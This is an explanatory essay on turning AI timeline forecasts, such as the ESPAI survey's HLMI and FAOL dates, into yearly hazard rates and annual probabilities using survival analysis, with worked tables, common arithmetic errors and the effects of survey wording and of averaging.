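# Converting AI timeline forecasts into annual probabilities of transformative AI

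## What a timeline forecast says and what an annual probability adds

An AI timeline forecast estimates how likely a milestone in artificial intelligence is by one or more dates. The milestone may be a machine that can do any job a person can do, or a change in the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. The forecasters may be researchers answering a survey or a single analyst with a model. For example, a group of researchers might put the chance of such a milestone at 50% within 20 years.

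A timeline forecast is not enough for someone who has to weigh costs and benefits year by year. For example, a philanthropic funder that pays for better scientific institutions spends the money now, but the gains in income and health arrive over decades. The funder estimates those gains by extending past trends, which will no longer be a guide if AI transforms the economy first. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) deals with this by assuming a fixed yearly chance that past trends cease to apply, through AI or some other break, and by giving less weight to benefits that are further off.

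Suppose the funder expects one benefit in 10 years and another in 30. The forecast gives a 50% chance that the old trends still hold in year 20, but no probability for year 10 or year 30. There are two kinds of yearly probability, and dividing 50% by 20 gives the kind the funder does not need, 2.5% a year.

### Four quantities

The vocabulary used here comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, traces the methods to nineteenth-century insurers who needed to set profitable rates. The methods also apply to events other than death, and Rodríguez's *Survival Models*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, mentions age at marriage and length of stay in a job. Here the event is the arrival of an AI milestone, and "survival" means only that the milestone has not arrived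 yet.

Let t be the number of years since some start year. The *cumulative probability*, F(t), is the probability that the milestone has arrived by time t. Timeline forecasts give values of F(t), and the one above is F(20) = 0.5. The *survival probability*, S(t), is the probability that the milestone has not arrived by time t, so S(t) = 1 − F(t).

The *hazard rate*, h, is the instantaneous rate of arrival per year, given that the milestone has not arrived yet. Rodríguez defines it by taking the probability that the event happens in a short interval just after time t, given that it has not happened before, and dividing by the interval's length as that length shrinks to zero. The hazard also equals f(t)/S(t), where f(t) is the rate at which F is rising at time t. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading of 45 miles per hour, which is true at one instant and may change at the next.

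The *annual probability*, q, is the chance of arrival within the next year given no arrival so far:

q = [F(t + 1) − F(t)] / S(t)

If the hazard h is constant through the year, the annual probability is q = 1 − e^(−h). The two are close when both are small, so a hazard of 0.03 per year gives an annual probability of 2.96%. The gap widens as the hazard rises. Unlike a probability, a hazard can exceed 1, and a hazard of 2 per year gives an annual probability of 86%.

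The table below uses invented numbers for a milestone expected much sooner than the one in the opening example. Its cumulative probability rises by ten percentage points a year. The hazard column shows the constant rate within each year that produces that year's q.

| Year | F at year's end | S at year's end | Chance of arrival in this year, seen from the start | q, given no arrival before this year | h |
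|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 10% | 10.0% | 0.105 |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 10% | 11.1% | 0.118 |
| 3 | 30% | 70% | 10% | 12.5% | 0.134 |
| 4 | 40% | 60% | 10% | 14.3% | 0.154 |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 16.7% | 0.182 |

At the start of year 1, the chance that the milestone will arrive in year 5 is 10%. This is the unconditional chance, F(5) − F(4), and it already allows for the possibility that the milestone arrives earlier. If the milestone has not arrived by the start of year 5, only 60% of the original probability remains. Ten percentage points of that fall in year 5, so the chance of arrival that year is now 10/60, or 16.7%. This is the conditional chance, and it is the yearly hazard or annual probability used in a model.

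Mixing the two up spoils the arithmetic. Unconditional chances add: five tens make the 50% in the last row. Conditional chances do not, and adding the q column gives about 65%. What one can do with conditional chances is multiply the yearly odds of non-arrival, 0.900 × 0.889 × 0.875 × 0.857 × 0.833, which returns the correct 50%. Doing the same with the unconditional column, 0.9 five times over, gives 59%. (The hazards add as well, to 0.693, and e^(−0.693) is again 50%.)

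The funder's 2.5% is the unconditional chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year. If that chance is the same every year, the annual probability, which is conditional on transformative AI not having arrived earlier, is 2.5% in the first year, 4.8% in the twentieth and 100% in the fortieth. Few people who say "50% within 20 years" believe the annual probability rises this way.

### The same risk every year

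The simplest alternative to the straight line is a *constant hazard*, a hazard rate that is the same every year. The standard example is a radioactive isotope. An atom that has lasted a thousand years is no more likely to decay in the next minute than one that formed this morning, so physicists can describe the isotope's decay with one number, its half-life. Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the half-life is the median remaining lifetime from any moment.

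This gives the opening forecast a half-life of 20 years. The cumulative probability is 50% in year 20, 75% in year 40 and 87.5% in year 60. The annual probability, given that the milestone has not yet arrived, stays at about 3.4%. The unconditional probability falls from 3.4% in the first year to 1.7% in the twenty-first, because there is a 50% chance that the milestone has already arrived by then. The funder can now count the benefit due in year 10 at 71% and the one due in year 30 at 35%. The straight line would have given 75% and 25% from the same forecast.

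Under a constant hazard, the average wait is the reciprocal of the hazard, so a hazard of 0.05 a year means an average wait of 20 years. Corro uses this relation as the starting point for an actuarial method in *A Note on the Inverse Relationship Between Hazard and Life Expectancy*. The chance of arrival reaches 50% sooner, after a little less than 14 years, because a few very long waits pull the average up.

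A constant hazard is a strong assumption. If transformative AI hasn't arrived after 20 years, a forecaster who said "20 years" must say "20 more years" with the same confidence, whatever has happened in the meantime. Rodríguez considers the resulting exponential distribution central to the field but probably too simple to be useful on its own. It appeals to people who build models because a single number determines the probability for every year.

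### What counts as arrival

The arithmetic is the same for any milestone, but the funder's decision depends on the milestone. The event that would break the trends is *transformative AI*, a term that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, adopted for its planning. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A longer definition in the same essay lists developments that would probably qualify: AI that can do all the work of human scientists in developing some technology that drives such a transition; AI that can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016; or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver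 of such a transition.

The comparison with the industrial revolution is meant literally. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars.

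Transformative AI is awkward to ask about in a survey. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions of the term and found all of them somewhat ambiguous, including those based on the industrial revolution, since it is unclear what would count as comparable. Respondents also differ in what they can forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three stages: a capability exists somewhere, firms and others use it, and society measurably changes. AI researchers typically forecast the existence of a capability, and economists forecast the change in the economy. The big surveys use questions about what machines can do as a stand-in for transformative AI, because these are easier to define and cover the part AI researchers know most about.

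Two of the stand-ins come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) is reached when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and both come with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." FAOL as worded therefore does not require economic deployment, although Sarma and colleagues describe it as doing so, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents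 read it that way too.

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but did not reach 50% for FAOL until 2116, even though the two definitions seem similar. A user who substitutes one for the other therefore gets a very different yearly rate.

The labels also change meaning between surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used HLMI to mean *human*-level machine intelligence, which it defined as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is an easier target than doing every task better.

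*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an even looser term, so any forecast of it should state the definition used. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines it as software that matches the best humans at almost every cognitive task and costs no more than a human would. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey, used a different test in spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panelists forecast when more than half of them would agree that such a system exists. The forecasting site Metaculus includes general robotic abilities in its conditions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*,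 from 80,000 Hours, criticises that requirement as too strict and faults the definition for leaving out work over long horizons.

It is hard to say how well any of these stands in for transformative AI. Karnofsky expected that AI could transform the world while lacking many human abilities, for instance by speeding up a few important sciences, in which case the transformation would come before HLMI. It could also come long after HLMI. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after first adoption, though they doubt that software will spread as slowly.

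### Degrees of belief

In reliability engineering, a cumulative probability can be a fact about a population. In a NIST example, about 30% of a company's fuel pumps fail within five years, and anyone could check that figure by tracking enough pumps. Nobody can check a probability of transformative AI this way, because there is no population of histories in which to count arrivals. Davidson describes his probabilities as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances." *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first ESPAI, labels its main curve an aggregate subjective probability. Grace and colleagues warn against treating such predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

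The formulas still hold, since consistent degrees of belief obey the same rules as frequencies, but the hazard now describes a degree of belief. Davidson illustrates this with Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of an event from past trials, counting each year since the field's founding in 1956 as one failed attempt at AGI. After 64 failures, the rule puts the chance for the next year at 1 in 66, and after one more failure at 1 in 67. The estimate drops because another year without AGI is a little more evidence that AGI is hard to build, even if it has become no harder in the meantime. Davidson thinks these numbers are too high, because the rule starts from a 50% chance in the first year. An annual probability of 3.4% likewise restates what some people believed when they gave the forecast, and its decimal place comes from the arithmetic.

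Converting a forecast into an annual probability requires four choices, best made in this order. The first is which forecast to use, which also determines the milestone and the respondents. The second is the start year, since 2047 was 24 years away when the ESPAI respondents answered and is 21 years away in 2026. The third is the shape of the distribution, for which a constant hazard is the simplest option. The fourth is how to handle the forecast's conditions. The ESPAI question on HLMI included the assumption that science would continue without major negative disruption. The median LEAP expert's date for AGI, 2050, applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which that expert considers 80% likely.

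## Converting one probability and one date into a constant yearly rate

The user's choice of forecast and start year gives a cumulative probability F and the number of years T from the start year to the forecast's date. If the hazard is the same every year, F and T determine it. This hazard is the forecast's *implied rate*.

### Deriving the formulas

Cut a year into n equal pieces. With a constant hazard h, the chance of arrival in each piece is close to h/n, so the chance that the whole year passes without arrival is close to (1 − h/n)^n. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches e^(−h). For T years in a row, the chance of no arrival is that number multiplied by itself T times:

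S(T) = e^(−hT)

Sonnenberg and Beck (1993), in *Markov Models in Medical Decision Making*, use the same curve for groups of patients, where S(T) is the fraction who have not yet had a medical event such as a stroke. For a timeline forecast, S(T) is 1 − F. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides and dividing by −T gives the hazard:

h = −ln(1 − F)/T

The annual probability takes one more step. The chance that a single year passes without arrival is e^(−h), which is also the T-th root of 1 − F. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of arrival:

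q = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/T)

For a 50% chance within 20 years, 1 − F is 0.5, and its natural logarithm is −0.6931. Dividing by −20 gives a hazard rate h of 0.0347, or 3.47% a year. The twentieth root of 0.5 is 0.9659, so the annual probability q is 1 − 0.9659, or 3.41%. Raising 0.9659 to the 20th power gives back 0.50, the chance of no arrival in 20 years, which leaves the forecast's 50% chance of arrival.

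Medical modellers use the same shortcut when they know a median and need a probability per month. *Lenvatinib Plus Pembrolizumab vs. Chemotherapy in Pretreated Patients With Advanced Endometrial Cancer*, a cost-effectiveness analysis, uses 1 − 0.5^(1/median), which is the formula for q with F set to 50%. The analysts used it only to check monthly probabilities they had fitted to survival curves from a clinical trial, whereas a forecast with a single date has no curve to check against.

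The table gives the implied rate h and the annual probability q, written as h/q in percent per year, for some common combinations.

| Years to the date (T) | F = 10% | F = 25% | F = 50% | F = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.11 / 2.09 | 5.75 / 5.59 | 13.86 / 12.94 | 46.05 / 36.90 |
| 10 | 1.05 / 1.05 | 2.88 / 2.84 | 6.93 / 6.70 | 23.03 / 20.57 |
| 20 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 1.44 / 1.43 | 3.47 / 3.41 | 11.51 / 10.87 |
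| 50 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.58 / 0.57 | 1.39 / 1.38 | 4.61 / 4.50 |

Doubling the number of years halves h exactly and q approximately. For a median, the hazard in percent is about 69 divided by the number of years. Forecasts with different probabilities are harder to compare by eye. A 50% chance within 20 years implies a lower yearly rate than a 90% chance within 50 years, but a higher one than a 25% chance within 10 years.

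### Errors of arithmetic

One check catches most mistakes: 1 − (1 − q)^T has to give back F.

Dividing the probability by the number of years approximates the annual probability well only when the forecast probability is small. For a 90% chance within 20 years, division gives 4.5% a year, which produces a cumulative probability of only 60% over 20 years. The correct q is 10.9%. Whatever the value of T, the true hazard h is 5% larger than F/T when F is 10%, 39% larger when F is 50%, and more than two and a half times as large when F is 90%.

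The same error can occur when a model runs in months or quarters. *Rates & Probabilities*, a 2026 workshop lecture, explains that a rate is a speed and scales with time, while a probability accumulates and cannot pass 100%. In its example, children have a 10.8% chance per year of a new diagnosis of elevated blood lead. Dividing by four gives 2.7% a quarter, while the correct figure is 2.8%, a gap that matters only for very large groups. Short AI timelines produce bigger gaps. A 90% chance within five years means an annual probability of 36.9%, but a twelfth of that, 3.1% a month, compounds to only 31% over a year. Sonnenberg and Beck advise dividing the hazard by 12 and then converting it to a monthly probability, which here is 3.8%.

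Confusing h with q starts to matter once rates pass about 10% a year. For a 90% chance within five years, h is 46.1% and q is 36.9%. Using 46.1% as the yearly chance of arrival gives 95% by year five, and using 36.9% as h in 1 − e^(−hT) gives 84%. A model that steps forward one year at a time, as Davidson's does according to Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors*, takes q as its input, while a continuous-time model takes h.

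Another mistake is to stop before the final subtraction. The T-th root of 1 − F is a yearly survival factor, the chance that a year passes *without* transformative AI arriving. The mistake is obvious for a forecast of 50% within 20 years, because it gives a 96.6% chance of arrival every year. It is much less obvious for 90% within three years, where the survival factor is 46.4% and the annual probability is 53.6%. Entering F instead of 1 − F is even harder to notice. It turns 90% within 20 years into 0.53% a year, which is the correct answer for 10% within 20 years. When F is 50%, the mistake doesn't change the result, so testing a spreadsheet only on median forecasts won't reveal it.

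### Median and mean

The date by which a forecast reaches 50% is the median. Under a constant hazard h, NIST gives the median wait as ln 2/h, or about 0.693/h. The mean wait is 1/h, which is 1.44 times the median, so a 50% chance within 20 years implies a mean wait of 28.9 years. Someone who mistakes the 20 years for the mean will set the hazard at 1/20, or 5% a year, which raises the calculated chance of arrival by year 20 from 50% to 63%.

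Even for a true mean wait, the reciprocal equals the hazard only if the hazard is constant, as ReliaWiki's *Exponential Distribution Functions* notes. In an example from Corro, the average remaining wait is 9.0 years at the start, 9.5 years after one year and 9.0 again after two. Taking reciprocals gives a hazard of about 11% throughout, but the hazards that produce those waits are 16% in the first year and 5% in the second.

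A mean date also cannot replace the whole distribution. Sonnenberg and Beck describe a patient on blood thinners whose average wait for a haemorrhage is 20 years. If a modeller places a fatal bleed at year 20, the patient is certain to live 20 more years in the model. If the patient's normal life expectancy is shorter than that, the fatal bleed appears to lengthen life. A funder who assumes transformative AI will arrive at year 29 makes a similar mistake, counting every earlier benefit in full and every later one as zero.

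### What a "two-year timeline" may mean

In conversation, people often give a timeline as a bare number of years. In *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, Lewis (2026) reports having first assumed that such a number was a mean, but now guesses that most people intend the median, because Metaculus, Epoch AI and ESPAI all report medians where they define their measure. Some forecasters use another percentile, such as the 90th. A commenter on the post usually thinks of the mode, the most likely date, and says it tends to make timelines look shorter.

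The rate depends heavily on what "two years" means. The annual probability is 29% if two years is the median, 39% if it is the mean (a hazard of 0.5), and 68% if it is the date by which the speaker is 90% sure AI will have arrived. If it is the mode, no constant hazard fits. A constant hazard gives an exponential distribution, whose mode is its starting point according to ReliaWiki, so the most likely moment of arrival is always now. A forecaster who thinks a date two years away is the most likely must believe that the hazard will rise before then.

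The mean has a further problem, and it is the main point of Lewis's post. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AGI never arrives, perhaps because of an earlier catastrophe or a permanent ban. An average over all outcomes then has to include a 5% share of an endless wait, which makes it infinite, or undefined if "never" does not count as a date. One can still take the mean over the cases in which AGI does arrive, but that is a conditional mean and needs a label. The median exists as long as the chance of "never" is below 50%. (A constant hazard itself leaves no room for "never", because S(T) shrinks towards zero, so a forecast that allows for it needs an adjustment before conversion.)

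News coverage of the scenario *AI 2027* shows how easily people confuse the measures. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI go from automating programming to far exceeding the best humans at every cognitive task within about a year. Co-author Eli Lifland says in the podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the whole team considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, also had a median of 2027 when the writing began, but it had moved to 2028 by publication.

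Nine months later, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes the *Washington Post* for comparing this new median with the old mode. Several other newspapers compared the old mode with the result of running a new model with every input set to its median, which can differ considerably from the model's median arrival date. Kokotajlo's median had moved back by about two and a half years, and comparing the new median with the old mode made the change look a year larger. Mistaking the mode for the median would also have distorted a conversion made when *AI 2027* was published. Counting whole years from 2025, a median of 2027 gives an annual probability of 29%, while the actual median of 2028 gives 21%.

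### What one point leaves open

A single cumulative probability doesn't determine when an event is likely to happen within the period it covers. *Rates & Probabilities* illustrates this with 100 people, 40 of whom die within four years. The four-year risk is 40% whenever the deaths occur, but the death rate depends on their timing. If all the deaths come at the end of the four years, the group has lived 400 person-years and the rate is 0.10 per person-year. If they all come at the end of the first year, the group has lived only 280 person-years and the rate is 0.143. If the hazard is constant, the rate is 0.128.

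Many different curves pass through 50% in year 20. The hazard could be negligible for 15 years and then jump, or it could be high now and fade. The simplest curve has a constant hazard, which is its only unknown, so one point determines it. Fitting a curve with two parameters requires a second point or an assumption.

A constant rate set by one probability and one date also determines the date for every other probability. Ord, writing about how AI agents fail at long tasks, gives a general formula: the ratio of the times at which survival falls to two different levels equals the ratio of the levels' logarithms. For a 50% chance within 20 years, the formula gives a 10% chance within 3 years, 25% within a little over 8 and 90% within 66. A forecaster who would reject those dates does not believe in a constant hazard, so asking about them is an easy way to test the assumption.

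The curves can diverge widely away from the point they share. Ord later abandoned the constant rate for AI agents after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that their hazard falls as a task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord reports that two curves with falling hazards fitted the test results about equally well, yet the longest task an agent could complete 99% of the time was 20 times as long on one curve as on the other. Those curves were fitted to results from many tasks, whereas one probability and one date give only a single point.

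AI Futures Project's record of its members' old forecasts includes one with only a single probability and date. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and the project guesses that this meant a median of around 2070. A constant hazard that gives 30% by 2040 reaches 50% in 2061. The project's later median therefore implies that the hazard falls after 2040, or that there is some chance human-level machine intelligence never arrives.

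In 2021, Lifland roughly shared Karnofsky's published forecast of a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Counted from 2021, these imply constant annual probabilities of at least 0.7%, about 1.8% and about 1.4%, respectively. For a decision that depends on the years before 2036, the rate based on the 2060 median could be as much as two and a half times too high.

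## Choosing the forecast: question wording and the combining of answers

Converting a forecast takes one probability and one date. To get these from a survey of thousands of people, the organisers must decide how to word the question and how to combine the answers. These decisions can change the resulting annual rate substantially. At a 50-year horizon, the median answer to one version of the question in the 2023 round of ESPAI implies a rate of 4.6% a year, and the median answer to another version implies 0.2%.

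### From questionnaires to headline dates

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 15% of those they reached took part. The team assigned the questions at random and received 1,714 usable answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL).

Throughout the survey, half the respondents received *fixed-probabilities* questions, which asked how many years it would take for the chance that the milestone had arrived to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received only *fixed-years* questions, which asked for the probability of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. The mismatch between 40 and 50 began as a mistake in an earlier round, and the team kept it so that the rounds stayed comparable.

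Either way, each respondent supplied three points on a cumulative curve. The team fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points. Gamma distributions are a two-parameter family of waiting-time curves that includes the exponential. The team then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The survey's results page, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), calls the average curve the "aggregate forecast". The forecast's 50% date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%, not the average of people's dates or the median respondent's date.

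The survey reports contain no yearly rates. All the rates below come from applying the conversion formulas to the published dates and probabilities, counting from 2023, and are hazards (h) unless the text says otherwise. A 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, 24 years away, gives a hazard of 2.9% a year, which is an annual probability (q) of 2.8%. A 50% chance of FAOL by 2116, 93 years away, gives a hazard of 0.75% a year, which is an annual probability of 0.74%.

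The aggregate forecasts also include 10% dates, which allow a quick test of the constant-hazard assumption. A 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 implies an annual probability of 2.6%, and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037 implies 0.75%. These are close to the rates implied by the 50% dates, so both curves are roughly consistent with a constant hazard up to those dates. The nearly fourfold difference between the HLMI and FAOL rates comes from the wording of the question.

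### Tasks or occupations

FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The probability of FAOL by any date should therefore be at least as high as that of HLMI. In all three rounds, Grace and colleagues found the reverse, with the 50% date for FAOL more than sixty years later than the one for HLMI, and they say they do not know why.

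The two sets of questions differ in more than their definitions. The FAOL respondents first forecast when four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and then had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case may have made their forecasts later. Only the HLMI questions included the assumption that science would continue without disruption, so the FAOL answers may include some risk of disruption. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues add that some people may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks.

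Asking about jobs first already had a large effect in 2016. Among people asked for a probability 20 years ahead, AI Impacts found a figure of 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for all occupations, which imply yearly rates of 0.53% and 0.0005%.

Another result from 2023 weakly supports the HLMI date over the FAOL date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they joined it, and extended that pace in a straight line. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much nearer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. The support is weak because human-level performance in half of all research areas is not the same as human-level performance at everything.

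### Years or probabilities

Whether a survey asks about fixed years or fixed probabilities changes the rate. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, lists respondents' answers before any curve fitting. The table converts the median answer to each question.

| Question | Median answers | Implied rate from 2023, per year |
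|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 2.1%, 3.5%, 4.6% |
| HLMI, fixed years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 | 1.1%, 1.8%, 1.7% |
| FAOL, fixed probabilities | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0.26%, 0.99%, 2.3% |
| FAOL, fixed years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 | 0%, 0.10%, 0.21% |

The two HLMI rows allow a direct comparison at 20 years. Researchers asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% typically said in 20 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years typically said 30%. The team assigned the wording at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. At 50 years, the median HLMI respondent with fixed probabilities gave 90%, and the median FAOL respondent with fixed years gave 10%. These answers correspond to the rates of 4.6% and 0.2% mentioned at the start, which differ by a factor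 of 22.

The effect also appears for nearer milestones. Adamczewski reports that the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance that the job of retail salesperson would be automated by 2043. Among respondents who were instead asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

Using fitted curves, Grace and colleagues put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away for the group asked the fixed-probabilities question and 34 years away for the group asked the fixed-years question. These dates imply 4.1% and 2.0% a year. The headline figure of 24 years, or 2.9% a year, lies between them because the team gave the two wordings equal weight. They say in the preprint that they do not know which wording is more accurate. A user who has no view on this can do little better than keep the 2.9%.

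The choice of respondents affected the forecasts less than the question wording did. Grace and colleagues compared authors from the two venues used in 2022 with authors from the four new ones, and the 50% dates differed by about three months for HLMI and six years for FAOL. The largest demographic difference they describe is that respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else.

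### Fitting a curve to three answers

A gamma curve can pass through any two points of a cumulative forecast but usually not through three. Adamczewski checked the individual fits and found that the typical fit was acceptable but about the worst 15% were very poor. In the poor fits, the curve passes almost exactly through two of the answers and misses the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer.

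One respondent, for instance, gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The respondent's answer implies a rate of 1.5% a year, whereas the fitted value implies nearly 6%. The gap arises because the original analysis minimised the squared difference between the stated and fitted probabilities. This treats a miss of five percentage points near 99% as no worse than the same miss near 50%, even though it is far larger in terms of odds. Adamczewski prefers log loss, which penalises misses near 0% and 100% more heavily, but considers a "flexible" curve that passes through all three points better still. The flexible curves are Adamczewski's proprietary product, although the fitted versions for this survey are public.

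Neither change affected the aggregate much. Adamczewski also tried other standard families, such as the Weibull, with the same result, and does not fully understand why such visible errors have so little effect. One reason is probably that most fits were acceptable. The team also averages probabilities, which limits the effect of any one error. The error above is only ten percentage points for one person, and if 15% of respondents had errors of that size, all in the same direction, the average would move by 1.5 points.

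So a user who converts the published aggregate does not need to adjust the fitting. The fitting matters more when a user converts individual answers to rates before combining them, because an error in a probability near 100% can quadruple one person's rate.

### The mean and the median

How the curves are combined has a large effect. Grace and colleagues take the mean probability at each date, and Adamczewski takes the median. He also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he considers them two wordings of one question. His summary gives the years in which each curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%, so one can calculate a separate hazard for each interval. The hazard is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the survival probability at the interval's start to that at its end, divided by its length in years. The mean HLMI curve goes from 80% survival in 2031 to 50% in 2047, which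 gives ln(0.8/0.5)/16, or 2.9% a year.

| Curve | Years of 20%, 50%, 80% | 2023 to the 20% year | 20% to 50% | 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031, 2047, 2110 | 2.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| FAOL, mean | 2051, 2110, 2843 | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.13% |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median | 2048, 2073, 2103 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 3.1% |

(Adamczewski's version of the mean FAOL curve reaches 50% in 2110 instead of 2116.)

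On both mean curves, the rate is steady up to the 50% date and then drops, while on the pooled median curve it more than triples. A constant hazard fitted to the 50% date therefore overstates the chance of HLMI after that date for the mean curve and before it for the median curve. A constant 2.9% a year gives a 92% chance by 2110, compared with 80% on the mean curve. The 1.4% a year implied by a 50% chance by 2073 gives 29% by 2048, compared with 20% on the median curve.

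Adamczewski's curve differs from the published HLMI curve in two important ways. It pools the HLMI and FAOL answers, and it uses the median instead of the mean. The dates in the table are enough to separate the two effects roughly. The middle column below shows the effect of pooling alone by averaging the mean HLMI and mean FAOL curves, assuming a constant hazard between the published points.

| Year | HLMI, mean | HLMI and FAOL pooled, mean | HLMI and FAOL pooled, median |
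|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 51% | 34% | 20% |
| 2073 | 66% | 49% | 50% |
| 2103 | 78% | 62% | 80% |

Pooling lowers the probability by 16 or 17 points in every row and accounts for nearly all of the delay in the 50% date, from 2047 to 2073. This fits Adamczewski's remark that his method gives 50% years very similar to the original ones when he keeps the two questions apart. Switching to the median then makes the curve steeper, because it lowers the first row by 14 points and raises the last by 18 but hardly changes the middle one.

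The unfitted answers show the same pattern. For HLMI with fixed years, the mean probabilities after 10, 20 and 40 years were 18.3%, 34.7% and 54.6%, which imply an almost constant hazard, with annual rates of 2.0%, 2.1% and 2.0%. The medians of the same answers imply 1.1%, 1.8% and 1.7%. The gap between means and medians is proportionally much wider for FAOL, where the means imply about 0.6% a year at all three horizons and the medians imply between zero and 0.2%.

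Adamczewski explains the difference by plotting the distribution of FAOL respondents' probabilities for particular years. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority give very low probabilities, and a minority who give high ones pull up the mean. Around 2080 and 2100, the answers form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. For 2500, most respondents are nearly certain that FAOL will have arrived, but a group of sceptics holds the mean down.

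When answers cluster near zero and near 100%, the median can jump between the two. If 51% of respondents are near zero, the median is also near zero, but it rises to near 100% once a few of them move to the higher cluster. Part of the climb to 3.1% a year on the pooled curve may therefore come from the median moving between clusters rather than from a belief that arrival becomes more likely each year.

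### Why an average of constant rates slows down

The falling rate on the mean curves needs explaining as well, since few researchers would say that AI becomes less likely to arrive after 2047. Disagreement alone can produce it. Suppose one expert believes in a constant hazard of 10% a year and another in a constant 1%. The average of their survival probabilities is

S(t) = ½e^(−0.10t) + ½e^(−0.01t)

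The hazard of this average is an average of the two experts' rates, weighted in proportion to each expert's survival probability. At the start, both survival probabilities are 100%, so the weights are equal and the hazard is 5.5%. After 20 years without arrival, the fast expert's survival probability is 13.5% and the slow expert's is 81.9%, so the fast expert has only 14% of the weight.

| Years without arrival | Weight of the fast expert | Yearly rate of the average |
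|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 29% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 14% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 6% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 1% | 1.1% |

Each year without arrival is mild evidence for the slow expert, so an onlooker who began by trusting both experts equally should gradually give the fast one less weight. The average in this table therefore changes even though neither expert's view does, and it ends up at the slow expert's rate. Davidson's use of Laplace's rule applies the same reasoning to many possible rates instead of two.

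The decline is a general result. If w is the fast expert's weight and the two rates are a and b, differentiating the hazard gives

dh/dt = −w(1 − w)(a − b)²

The right-hand side is minus the variance of the rates under the current weights. It is negative whenever the experts disagree, and more negative the more they disagree. The same formula holds for a group of any size, with the variance taken across the whole group. If a member answers "never", their rate is zero, so the group's average rate falls towards zero and the average curve levels off below 100%. This is probably part of the reason the FAOL curve does not reach 80% until 2843.

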